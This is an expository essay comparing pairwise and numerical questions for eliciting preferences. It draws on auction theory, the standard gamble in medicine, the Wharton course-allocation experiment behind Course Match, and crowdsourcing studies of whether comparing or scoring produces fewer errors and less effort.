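# Asking people to compare or to put a number on it: pairwise and numerical questions for eliciting preferences

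## Two ways to ask what someone prefers

Preference elicitation is finding out what people want by asking them. Auctioneers do it when they sell radio spectrum, doctors before they recommend a risky test, and business schools when more students want a course than there are seats. The two basic methods are to show someone two options and ask which they prefer, or to show them one option and ask for a number that expresses how much it is worth to them.

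A numerical answer gives more information than a comparison, because putting numbers on two options also ranks them. But people can't report their own values without error, so this advantage doesn't settle which kind of question is better. A good deal of research on elicitation concerns how to deal with these errors.

### Orders and numbers

A person's preference order is the ranking of options implied by their preferences between each pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives two conditions for such a ranking. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. It is more doubtful that real people satisfy completeness than transitivity. If "preference" just means choice,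 anyone who is made to choose satisfies completeness, but if it means a judgement that one option is better, a forced choice can produce an answer from someone who had made no such judgement.

A utility function assigns a number to every option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The function is never unique. Someone who ranks three holidays can label them 3, 2 and 1, or 1000, 2 and 1, and both represent the ranking equally well. A ranking gives only ordinal information, which is the order of the options without the distances between them. Cardinal information includes the distances, so the gap between the first and second holidays can be compared with the gap between the second and third.

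The difference matters when anyone does arithmetic with the numbers. The encyclopedia's example has two pairs of prizes, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with utilities 0 and 5. If each prize in a pair is equally likely, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the ranking of all four prizes the same, but it raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now looks better. Adding ordinal numbers has the same defect. This is a problem because many options that people care about are sums of a kind.

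A bundle is a set of items that a person receives together, such as a schedule of five courses. In *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) describe a bidder by a valuation, a function *v* that gives a number *v*(*S*) for each bundle *S*. In a value query, the auctioneer presents *S* and the bidder reports *v*(*S*). In a comparison query, the asker presents two options and the person reports which is preferred. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) uses the term this way, but *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) uses it for the more demanding question of whether one option is worth more than a given multiple of another.

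Nobody can answer either kind of question about every bundle, because *m* items form 2^*m* bundles, counting the empty one. With 25 items, that is more than 33 million. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022) treats this as the key difficulty in assigning bundles, because the asker has to pick a few questions that people can practically answer and that help most in finding a good assignment.

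### What a number can mean

In an auction, the number is the most a bidder would pay for a bundle, in dollars, so it can be compared across bidders. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, give a small example that shows why auctioneers need comparable numbers. Bidder 1 values items A and B together at 8, A alone at 4 and B alone at 3. Bidder 2 values the pair at 9, A alone at 1 and B alone at 6. Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 yields a total value of 10, more than any other allocation. Suppose, though, that bidder 2 valued the pair at 12. Neither bidder's ranking would change, but the best allocation would now give both items to bidder 2. An auctioneer who asks only for rankings cannot tell these situations apart, and Hudson and Sandholm conclude that ranking questions alone cannot identify the allocation with the highest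 total value.

Prices also let auctioneers learn about values without asking bidders for a number. In a demand query, as Blumrosen and Nisan call it, the auctioneer announces a price for each item and the bidder names the bundle she would buy at those prices. They prove that the answer to any value query, which asks how much a bundle is worth to her, can be worked out from a number of demand queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Working out the answer to a single demand query may take exponentially many value queries. So asking people to choose can be more informative than asking for a number, as long as the options have prices.

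Asking for a dollar value loses most of its appeal when no money changes hands. A student cannot buy a seat in a seminar, so "what would you pay for it?" is a hypothetical question. The answer also depends partly on how rich the student is, and the school presumably doesn't want to reward wealth. Play money doesn't solve the problem, as Budish and Kessler (2016) explain in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, which discusses auctions where students bid points for courses. Someone who bids 10,000 real dollars and loses can spend them on something else, but a student who bids 10,000 points and loses may graduate with points she can't use. Her bid therefore depends on what else the points can buy before she graduates, and it is a poor guide to what the course is worth to her.

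A second way to give the number a meaning is to base it on the risks a person would accept. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, and can choose between Bangkok for sure and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. Decision theorists call this choice a standard gamble. If the person is indifferent at *p* = 3/4, then Bangkok sits at 3/4 on a scale that has Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary, so the scale could instead have Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. Cardinal information here means only the relative distances between the options, which are the same on both scales.

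In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) describe how interviewers run the procedure in medicine. The interviewer first assigns 1 to a best outcome and 0 to a worst outcome. The interviewer then describes a health condition and asks whether the person would take a single pill that cures it with probability *p* and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer changes *p* and asks again until the answer changes. Someone who would take the pill at 90 percent but refuse it at 80 percent values the condition between 0.8 and 0.9.

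Each step here is a comparison query, so the standard gamble builds a number entirely from comparisons. If the interviewer halves the remaining interval each time, seven correct answers narrow the value to within a hundredth. But that precision depends on the last few questions, which fall close to the point of indifference, where people make the most errors, according to Chajewska and colleagues. They also report that the final value shifts with the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. Their model of prenatal testing has more than 70 realistic outcomes, so a full interview would take about 490 questions at seven per outcome.

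An older dispute is about whether the resulting number measures what the asker wants. The procedure assumes that people judge a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. A person who dislikes gambling will demand a high *p* before giving up any sure outcome, so the sure outcome will score high for a reason that has little to do with its merits. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that Leonard Savage warned against confusing this kind of utility with utility in riskless situations, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". In the same discussion, Peter Wakker observes that game theorists already use the function as a unit of exchange between players, and that this use is as disputable as any application to decisions without risk. The worry seems fair for an asker who wants to assign courses,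 since nobody filling in the form faces a lottery between two schedules.

The asker also cannot add these numbers up across people. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 3/4 even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

The third possibility is points on a scale with no outside unit, which is what most questionnaires use. The meaning of a score then depends on how the asker defines the ends of the scale. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease in Hungary*, 0 stood for the worst health the patient could imagine and 100 for the best, so the end points depended on each patient's imagination. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, respondents put their favourite of four health states at the top of the scale and their least favourite at the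 bottom, then placed the other two in between. Adding a fifth, better state would have pushed the others down even if respondents felt the same about them.

Someone can check a value expressed in money or gambles by offering the person a choice. If a bidder says that a bundle is worth $40, the auctioneer can offer it at $39 and at $41. If a patient's answers put a condition at 0.8, the interviewer can offer the gamble at 0.75 and 0.85. By contrast, the only way to test a course rating of 60 points is to combine it with other ratings, derive a preference between two options, and see whether the person agrees.

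### Three items, two people

Suppose Ana and Ben have additive preferences, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items. Ana gives item *a* 60 points, *b* 50 and *c* 20. Ben gives them 60, 35 and 20. Both rank *a* over *b* over *c*, but Ana prefers the bundle {*b*, *c*} to {*a*}, by 70 to 60, while Ben prefers {*a*} to {*b*, *c*}, by 60 to 55.

So a ranking of items does not settle every preference between bundles, even in the simplest case, where values add. Three items make eight bundles and 28 pairs of bundles. If all values are positive, the item ranking determines the preference in every pair except the best item against the other two together. With four items, it leaves ten of 120 pairs open. One of those ten compares the best and worst items with the two in the middle, so the problem also arises for bundles of equal size, such as five-course schedules.

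A direct comparison query shows which of the two compared bundles a person prefers. If Ana is asked to choose between {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}, her answer reveals that *v*(*b*) + *v*(*c*) is greater than *v*(*a*). Ben's answer reveals the opposite inequality. Neither needs to produce a number, and the asker doesn't need to assume additivity to believe the answer. But the asker doesn't learn the margin, since Ana would give the same answer whether {*b*, *c*} were ahead by one point or by forty.

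The example also shows a problem with point scales. Suppose Ben has the same preferences but rates everything 10 points higher, at 70, 45 and 30. The gaps between items are unchanged, but {*b*, *c*} has gained 20 points and {*a*} only 10. The sums now favour {*b*, *c*}, 75 to 70, so a computer using his ratings would give him the wrong bundle. When bundles differ in size, zero on the scale has to mean "no better than going without", and people who rate things out of 100 don't necessarily use it that way. If all the bundles have the same number of items and the person rates every item, adding the same amount to each rating doesn't change which bundle has the highest total.

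Additivity is often false. Two items can be complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values, or substitutes, worth less. A language for reporting preferences can allow for this with adjustments, which are bonuses or penalties for receiving two particular items together. When Budish and Kessler's students reported their preferences over course schedules, a student who wanted either of two accounting courses, but not both, could enter a large penalty for the pair. The value of a bundle is then the sum of its item values plus any adjustments for pairs inside it. If Ana adds a penalty of 15 for having *b* and *c* together, {*b*, *c*} drops to 55 and she should get {*a*} after all.

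With 25 courses, a student could describe her preferences with at most 25 values and 300 adjustments for pairs of courses, instead of a separate value for each of 33 million bundles. But these adjustments cannot express every possible ranking, because some preferences concern three or more courses at once. A comparison between two whole schedules reflects those preferences too, at least if the student notices them.

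### How much an answer can carry

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much the asker can learn from an answer. A forced choice between two options has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, and less if the asker could have guessed the result. Asking Ana whether she prefers {*a*, *b*} to {*a*}, for example, yields almost no information. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and can carry about 6.7 bits at most. Sorting ten items completely by forced choices takes at least 22 questions in the worst case. Ten scores give a complete order, barring ties, and also show how far apart the items are.

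A person who in practice uses only five positions on the scale gives at most 2.3 bits of information per score, and some of that may be noise. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found that, on a range of tasks, comparisons derived from people's scores contained more errors than comparisons people made directly. If people compared two things by scoring each and checking which score was higher, direct comparisons could not contain more information than the scores. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no manipulation of data can add information to it. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people don't compare this way. Scores are also affected by the rater's habits, such as general generosity or a standard that drifts over the session, which a direct choice between two options mostly avoids.

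Cognitive load is the mental effort that a question demands of the person answering it. Researchers gauge it by signs such as time taken, errors, reported effort and dropping out. The adolescents in the health study rated the difficulty of each method on a four-point scale straight after using it. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) cites behavioural research in which cognitive load affects the quality of responses.

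Hudson and Sandholm suggested that comparisons may be easier than valuations, because a bidder can sometimes see easily that one bundle is better than another even when calculating what it is worth would take a lot of effort. In a simulation with two bidders and ten items, they counted a comparison as a tenth of the effort of a value query, and alternating between the two reduced the average effort of finding the best allocation from 361 to 324. The saving is modest, and the one-tenth figure was their assumption. Only experiments can establish how much easier comparisons are for actual people and for options as complicated as a semester's courses.

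In their experiment, Budish and Kessler assume that a student's direct choice between two schedules shows her true preference, and they use it to judge the numbers she reported. This is a reasonable starting point, though a choice can also be wrong, particularly between schedules that are nearly tied. How much trust an answer needs depends on what the asker will do with it. A school can learn whether a student would rather keep her schedule or swap it from one sound comparison. But to rank millions of schedules she has never looked at, the school needs her to put numbers on courses, and it has to know how often those numbers would lead it to a schedule she likes less.

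## Can people put numbers on bundles? The Wharton experiment

In 2011 Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, was considering replacing the auction in which its students bid points for courses. One possible replacement required each student's ranking of every schedule she could take. No student could write out that ranking, so a computer would have to build it from numbers she put on individual courses. Budish and Kessler designed an experiment to find out whether students could report those numbers accurately enough. The students also compared whole schedules directly, so the experiment collected both kinds of answer from the same people.

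### A market run by a computer

The candidate was approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI, which Eric Budish proposed in 2011. It is a market with play money in which a computer buys courses for the students. Students report their preferences, and each receives nearly the same budget, which in the experiment was 5,000 points plus a small random amount. The computer then looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats if every student takes her favorite schedule among those she can afford. Each student gets that schedule.

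The random amounts break ties. If two students with 5,000 and 5,001 points both badly want the last seat in a course, a price of 5,001 gives it to the second. The equilibrium is only approximate because there may be no prices that match demand to seats exactly.

A student in this market doesn't have to guess what others will bid, because the computer spends her points after it has found the prices. The instructions compared this to sending someone to the supermarket with your food budget and a list of the ingredients you like. A list of favourites isn't enough, because the shopper has to make tradeoffs at prices you don't know when you write it. Similarly, a student who likes popular courses may only be able to afford a schedule far down her ranking, and the computer needs enough information about her preferences to identify that schedule.

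The experiment had about 50,000 possible schedules, and Budish and Kessler estimate that a real Wharton semester might have hundreds of millions. Students therefore reported their preferences in a simple language. A student gave her favourite course section 100 points and any other section that interested her between 1 and 100, and sections she left blank counted as 0. She could also enter adjustments for pairs of sections, and the computer added up these numbers to value each schedule. To help students notice mistakes, the software had a button that listed the ten schedules that scored highest under their current numbers.

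The computer used each student's values only to rank schedules for that student, and it never compared one student's values with another's. How much higher a student rated one course than another mattered only because it could change which schedule had the larger total.

### Twenty-five courses and nineteen questions

Budish and Kessler recruited 132 Wharton MBA students and ran eight sessions of 14 to 19 people. Every session offered the same 25 course sections from the coming spring, skewed towards popular ones, with only three to five seats in each. Students imagined this was their last semester and tried to get the best five-course schedule they could. They did this twice, once with a shortened version of Wharton's auction and once with A-CEEI, and half the sessions started with each. For A-CEEI they had ten minutes to enter their values.

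Each student then saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which one she preferred, and whether she preferred it slightly, plainly or strongly. The first pair was the two schedules she had just received, one from each system, and the last question repeated that pair with the sides swapped. In up to twelve questions, she compared her own schedule with another student's, to test whether she envied anyone. In the others, she compared her A-CEEI schedule with the one she would have received if her budget had been 10 or 30 percent larger or smaller.

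Experiments on allocation systems usually assign preferences to subjects so that the experimenter knows what they are. The experimenter tells a subject that one bundle is worth $25 to her, and pays her $25 if she gets it. That wouldn't have worked here, because a student who is told that marketing is worth 100 points and accounting 80 only has to type the numbers back in, and the hard part is finding numbers for her own preferences. Nobody can look up a student's real preferences to check her numbers, so Budish and Kessler judge the numbers by her direct choices, since picking one of two schedules is much simpler than describing a ranking of 50,000.

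They call it a contradiction when a student's reported values rank two schedules the opposite way from her direct choice.

### How often the numbers failed

The median student gave a positive value to 12 of the 25 sections and made no adjustments, while the average number of adjustments was 1.08. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, take this sparse use as a sign that cognitive limits keep students from reporting everything they care about, unless their preferences are close to additive. That may be right about the adjustments, but the instructions recommended valuing at least 12 sections, which is a simpler explanation for the median of 12.

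Reported values agreed with the direct choice in 84.41 percent of 1,661 comparisons, and in 92.11 percent of the 735 where the student said she strongly preferred one schedule. Budish and Kessler's totals imply that the values contradicted about 8 percent of strong preferences, 17 percent of plain ones and 33 percent of slight ones. A coin flip would contradict 50 percent, so the values were not much use for predicting slight preferences. However, a student who ends up with the wrong schedule loses least when her preference was slight.

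The median contradiction was modest. The student's values put the wrong schedule ahead by 38 points, which is about 13 percent of that schedule's total and roughly a third of the value of one favourite course. In about 15 percent of contradictions, the gap was more than 100 points, the value of a whole favourite course. Budish and Kessler call contradictions this large exceedingly rare because they made up only 2.41 percent of all comparisons, but most of those comparisons were not contradictions.

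Of the 126 students who answered comparison questions, 75.4 percent had at least one contradiction. The average student answered about 13 questions, so there were many chances for a contradiction. If every answer had independently carried the same 15.6 percent risk, almost 90 percent of students would have had at least one. The lower actual figure suggests that some students reported their preferences considerably better than others. Students with above-median grades had slightly fewer contradictions, by about 4 percentage points, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

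Soumalias and colleagues later wrote that about 16 percent of students in the experiment would have preferred another schedule, with a median utility difference of 13 percent. But the 16 percent is a share of comparisons, and the corresponding share of students is 75.4 percent. The 13 percent is the median margin by which students' own numbers favoured the schedule they had rejected, so it measures how far off the numbers were, not how much better off students would have been with the other schedule.

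### When the order of the courses is not enough

A student who assigns numbers to courses can put the courses in the wrong order, or order them correctly but get the differences between the numbers wrong. Budish and Kessler separated these two errors by checking whether the order of a student's courses alone was enough to rank a given pair of schedules.

Suppose schedule A contains her 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourite courses, and schedule B her 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. A's best course ranks above B's best, A's second best above B's second best, and so on. A must therefore have the larger total whatever numbers she chose, as long as they respect her order. Her values could only wrongly predict which schedule she prefers if she had misordered the courses or cared about something other than the sum.

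Now suppose that A contains her 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th favourites, and B her 3rd to 7th. A has the two best courses and the three worst, so the order of the courses doesn't determine which bundle she prefers. If her ten values are 100, 95, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 30, 25 and 20, A is worth 270 and B 250. If they are 100, 90, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 30, 20 and 10, A is worth 250 and B 350. A student who gets the values slightly wrong can easily rank the bundles wrongly.

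Budish and Kessler excluded the 87 comparisons that involved an adjustment, leaving 1,574. In 369 of these, the ranking of the bundles depended on the sizes of the values; in the rest, the order of the values was enough to determine it. Contradictions were about 21 percentage points more likely in the 369 comparisons than in the rest. Given an overall contradiction rate of 15.8 percent, this implies rates of roughly 32 percent and 11 percent, respectively.

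Part of that difference comes from how close the two schedules are in value, rather than from people's ability to report sizes. When one schedule is better course by course, it is usually better by a lot, so almost any sensible set of numbers will rank the pair correctly. When each schedule has some advantages, the totals tend to be close. Budish and Kessler therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for the gap between the two reported totals, and the difference fell from 21 points to 15. Controlling instead for how strongly the student said she preferred her choice left it at about 18. Neither control is perfect, since the reported gap is calculated from the same numbers whose accuracy is in question, and three grades of preference are coarse. Still, a difference of 15 points is almost as large as the average contradiction rate, and any effect of closeness that the controls missed would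 have to be large to account for it.

The experiment doesn't test whether Wharton should have asked students to rank courses instead of scoring them. No student was asked for a ranking, and the fairly reliable order came from the same scores as the unreliable distances. A ranking of courses also wouldn't have shown the computer which schedule the student preferred in those 369 comparisons, 23 percent of the total. The scores got about two thirds of them right, which is poor compared with the other pairs but better than guessing, and A-CEEI has to rank these schedules somehow.

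Some contradictions may have arisen because the language didn't let students express preferences about how their classes were spread over the week. On the advice of Wharton's course committee, Budish and Kessler looked at two features that some students value highly: having at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, and having no day with long gaps between classes. Contradictions were 6 percentage points more likely when the schedule with the lower total had one of these features and the other didn't, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Having a class every day seemed to matter more than avoiding gaps, but that result is based on only 15 contradictions.

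Students could express other preferences, but doing so was tedious. A student who wanted at most one of five similar courses would have needed ten adjustments, one for each pair. The few adjustments that students entered seem to have done no harm, since comparisons involving them had slightly fewer contradictions than the rest. With only 87 such comparisons, that difference could easily be chance.

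### What the errors cost

According to the values students reported, A-CEEI gave 79 of them a better schedule than the auction did and 35 a worse one, a lead of 44. When the same students compared the two schedules directly, 56 consistently chose the one from A-CEEI and 42 the one from the auction, a lead of 14. Of the rest, 17 changed their minds between the first question and the last, and 17 had received the same schedule from both systems.

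A lead of 14 is weak evidence. Budish and Kessler report a p-value of 0.094 from a one-sided test for an advantage to A-CEEI. They acknowledge that a two-sided test would double it, which would make the result insignificant even at the 10 percent level. The results by session favor A-CEEI more strongly, as it won a majority in six sessions and tied in the other two. When asked at the end which system they preferred, students gave an average answer of 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference.

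Fairness shows a similar pattern. When envy was measured by direct choices, 40 students envied fewer of their classmates' schedules under A-CEEI and 23 envied fewer under the auction. When it was measured by reported values, the split was 35 to 4, and far more students appeared to envy nobody under either system.

Not all of the drop from 44 to 14 is welfare that better reporting would recover. A-CEEI gave each student the schedule with the highest total, by her own numbers, that fit her budget. If she overrated a course by mistake, she was more likely to get it, and the same inflated number then made her schedule look better in the evaluation. Auction schedules came from bids, so such mistakes inflated their evaluations much less. Budish and Kessler treat the 79 to 35 result as an upper bound on what A-CEEI could achieve with more accurate reports, which seems right.

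### Is a direct choice the truth?

These error rates all assume that direct choices are correct. The repeated question gives a way to check this. Of the 115 students who saw the same pair twice with the sides swapped, 17 (14.8 percent) changed their answer.

If each of a student's two answers is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, she changes her answer when exactly one is wrong. This happens with probability 2*p*(1−*p*). Setting this equal to 0.148 gives a *p* of about 0.08, or about one wrong direct choice in twelve.

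That is a substantial share of the 15.6 percent contradiction rate. If choices had an 8 percent error rate, unrelated to errors in the values, then the values would have misranked only about 9 percent of pairs. In a little under half of the contradictions, the student's numbers would be right and her choice wrong. The same correction applied to the central test gives about 3 percent for pairs that the order could settle and 28 percent for pairs that depended on sizes. So the difference between orders and sizes remains, and random mistakes in the choices would have made it look smaller than it was. This would not hold if students also chose less reliably between the schedules that depended on sizes, which is quite possible when the totals are close.

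The 8 percent is a rough figure and could be too high or too low. A student who overlooks an early class both times makes the same mistake twice but looks consistent. But the repeated pair was probably harder than most, because both schedules came from her attempts to get the courses she liked best. Many of the other questions compared her schedule with a classmate's, which could be worth as little as half as much to her.

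The reversals could also mean that the students had no preference. The form had no option for "indifferent", so a student who liked both schedules equally had to pick one anyway. If she picked at random each time, she would reverse herself half the time, so 17 reversals would imply about 34 indifferent students and no errors by anyone else. The strength ratings are consistent with either explanation. Eight of the 17 expressed a stronger preference in one answer than in the other, which hints at a real leaning, while the other nine gave equally strong answers in opposite directions.

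Budish and Kessler accept that the reversals could reflect indifference, mistakes or random answers. They reply that random answers would make it harder to find any difference between the two systems, so noise can't have produced A-CEEI's advantage. Asking the question twice should also have kept the count of 56 to 42 fairly free of random mistakes, since under the independent-error model fewer than 1 percent of the students who gave the same answer twice would have been wrong both times. Most of the contradictions come from comparisons that were asked only once and so lack this check.

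Budish and Kessler make a similar argument about incentives. The students' choices did not affect their real schedules, and the only payment was two $250 prizes per session for randomly chosen participants. Wharton would not agree to real stakes, or to a field trial with some students on each system. If some students tried as hard as they would in real life and the rest answered at random, Budish and Kessler argue, the random answers would make reports look less accurate and A-CEEI look less beneficial, so the results would, if anything, understate both. Half-hearted effort is a harder case, but the students already knew the auction and had never used A-CEEI, so it probably hurt A-CEEI more.

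This argument is a good defence of the claim that reports were accurate enough. It is less helpful for judging how accurate people's numbers are, because it implies that the contradiction rate is too high. Students with real courses at stake and more than ten minutes to think might do better. This problem affects the finding about orders and sizes less, because students who answered at random would have pushed both contradiction rates towards 50 percent, narrowing the difference between them.

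### From the laboratory to Course Match

Wharton adopted A-CEEI a few months later and began using it in autumn 2013 under the name Course Match. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe the system in *Course Match*. Students value each course from 0 to 100 and can adjust the value of any pair by between −200 and 200 points. A half-credit course counts for half its value. Adjustments are limited because some students in early tests thought a huge adjustment would get them around the cap of 100, not realising that only relative values matter.

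The experiment changed how Wharton asked for the numbers more than which numbers it asked for. According to Budish and Kessler, the school kept the experiment's language for reporting preferences because students had used it reasonably well with hardly any training. It then trained students extensively, with much of the training on how to think about the sizes of their values, because students in the experiment had the most trouble with this. It extended the list of top schedules well beyond ten, so that students could check how they had ranked the schedules they were likely to get. It also began showing students the final prices, after participants in the experiment complained that A-CEEI was a black box.

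Wharton considered letting students adjust the value of three or more courses together but decided that the extra complexity wasn't worth it. Keeping the language simple also made the search for prices feasible. For spring 2014, that search alone took seven servers 48 hours. They solved about 4.5 billion small problems, each of which found one student's best schedule at one set of prices. This was feasible because the value of a schedule was just the sum of course values and pair adjustments. Course Match adds two stages to the original search because a real school can't exceed the capacity of its rooms. It first raises prices until no course is over its maximum, then gives students 10 percent more budget to spend on seats that are still empty. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) reports that a variant of a much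 faster algorithm is now in production.

Between the last year of the auction and the first year of Course Match, the share of students who rated the system as effective rose from 24 to 53 percent, and the share who thought it allocated classes fairly rose from 28 to 65 percent. Budish and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that students could report their preferences accurately, because those who couldn't would probably have been unhappy with their schedules. The inference is weak because the auction was unpopular and becoming more so, and students could easily have preferred its replacement even if their numbers were wrong as often as in the laboratory. Students also never see the schedules that better numbers would have got them. Soumalias and colleagues still considered reporting mistakes serious enough to design a version of Course Match that asks students to compare schedules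 after they enter their numbers.

The strongest outside criticism is that Course Match burdens students and lacks public data. Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, point out that it encourages students to study a 12-page manual, which may suit MBA students better than undergraduates at a large public university. In their own survey at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, they spared students effort by asking them to rate only individual courses, not bundles, from 1 to 7, with an extra option for required courses. They also note that Course Match is a commercial product with no public code or large public dataset. Outside researchers therefore can't easily check whether the training reduced the errors that the experiment found. Budish has disclosed a stake in the company that Wharton set up to sell Course Match.

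## Measuring the effort and error of each kind of question

A 12-page manual suggests that putting numbers on courses takes effort. The evidence that comparing two options takes less effort is thinner than many papers on elicitation suggest. When a question has a true answer, people usually make fewer errors if they compare than if they give a number. It is much less clear that this holds for questions about their own tastes, or that comparisons are quicker to answer.

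### Signs of effort

Nobody can observe mental effort directly, and each of the usual signs of it can mislead. Response time is the easiest to record, since an online form can log it without asking anything extra. But someone may answer quickly because the question is easy or because they don't care, and slowly because they are confused or because they are interested. Response time also includes reading, so a choice between two long descriptions will take a while even if the person knows what she wants as soon as she finishes reading.

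Errors are harder to measure than effort, because nobody can look up a person's true preferences. Researchers therefore check whether people give the same answer twice, whether their answers are consistent with each other, or whether other people agree. These checks don't directly measure accuracy, because a person can repeat a mistake, and two people who disagree about a seminar may both be reporting their tastes accurately. The error rate can also be low even when the questions take a lot of effort, if people spend longer on the harder ones.

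Researchers can ask people how hard they found a task instead of guessing from their behaviour. The adolescents in the health study could compare the methods because they rated each one they had used, but in other studies each person uses only one method. People may also find a task easy because they haven't noticed what it requires. For example, a student can put numbers on 12 courses without difficulty and still misstate how much more they prefer one course to another.

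When people drop out, the asker loses their answers. But the drop-out rate only reflects effort large enough to make someone leave, and people who care about the result will put up with a lot. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) uses data from more than 150 rounds of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Voters spent longer on more complex ballots, such as those with more projects, but were no more likely to abandon them, so these ballots look more demanding when measured by time but not by drop-out rate. Residents who dislike long ballots may also never open one, and neither measure would include them.

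Theoretical work often avoids these problems by counting questions. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* studies how to find out how a population is divided, which requires knowing people's favourites within sets of several options. In one of its two methods, a voter compares the first two options, then the winner with the third, and so on, which takes *k* − 1 comparisons for *k* options. The other method gets a full ranking, which takes roughly *k* log *k* comparisons. For five options, the first method takes four comparisons and the second takes at least seven. The paper defines a method's maximum cognitive load as the largest number of comparisons any voter must make, and shows that methods with a lower load need more voters.

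This is a reasonable way to compare two methods that both use only comparisons. But it assumes that every comparison takes the same effort, which the paper lists as a limitation. It also doesn't measure how much effort a numerical question takes, so it can't help someone choose between numerical questions and comparisons.

### The sources behind the claim

Soumalias and colleagues justify asking students to compare schedules by saying that a comparison query is "known to have low cognitive load". Neither of the two papers they cite for this measured how much effort people put into comparisons.

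Vincent Conitzer's *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* measures how many queries an algorithm needs to recover a ranking. In its experiments, a computer generated the rankings at random and answered the queries, and each data point is an average of five runs. Conitzer argues that a series of simple questions gives people a systematic way to work out their preferences, instead of leaving them to produce a whole ranking on their own. That is plausible, but a series of numerical questions would have the same advantage.

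The other source, Chajewska and colleagues, does discuss real people. They report that people find questions about their utilities hard, that interviewers need to train them beforehand, and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers. But the questions they describe are the comparisons in a standard gamble, and a pill that might kill you is unusually difficult to think about. Their report is therefore weak evidence about comparing course schedules, though if anything it is evidence that some comparisons are hard.

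*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) also cites Conitzer's paper, in an earlier conference version, for the claim that comparisons reduce cognitive load. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* cites the journal version to justify counting comparisons as a standard measure of load. So three recent papers support a claim about people with a study that had no human participants. The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence from other studies.

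### Seven tasks, scored and compared

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They designed seven tasks and gave each to 100 people, paying each person 20 cents. They randomly assigned workers either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. To compare the two versions, they converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items the worker had scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

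The table gives the figure for comparing before the one for scoring. The times per answer assume that each item appeared in one pair, so people who compared gave half as many answers as people who scored.

| Task | Items | Errors | Median time for the task | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% / 18% | 98 s / 181 s | 7.8 / 7.2 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 10 | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 6.2 / 7.0 |
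| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% / 46% | 84 s / 305 s | 10.5 / 19.1 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% / 31% | 66 s / 134 s | 13.2 / 13.4 |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 8 | 40% / 46% | 144 s / 525 s | 36.0 / 65.6 |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 22% / 27% | 105 s / 185 s | 10.5 / 9.3 |
| Quality of product taglines | 10 | 29% / 31% | 251 s / 342 s | 50.2 / 34.2 |

In all seven tasks, people made fewer errors when comparing than when giving numbers. The difference was biggest for distances, where the numbers ordered the pairs barely better than chance. This is strange, because someone who knows that New York is further from Los Angeles than from Boston should give the longer distance a larger number, even if she has only a rough idea of the mileage. Some of those errors may have come from careless typing.

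Only the last two tasks, on taglines and search results, are like preferences in having no true answer. For these, "error" means how often people disagreed with each other. The difference for taglines is two percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 50 people in each version, and disagreeing about a tagline may not be a mistake. The five-point difference for search results is better evidence, but whether a picture is relevant to the word "Internet" is less personal than whether you want to take a course. The experiment shows that comparing helps people report what they perceive or know, but it doesn't show much about whether comparing helps them report what they like.

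Workers took between 27 and 73 percent as long to compare items as to score them, but they also gave fewer answers. A worker who saw ten taglines in five pairs gave five answers rather than ten. Per answer, comparing was much faster than scoring for distances and spelling, about as fast for circles, ages and piano notes, and slower for search results and taglines, the two tasks closest to preferences.

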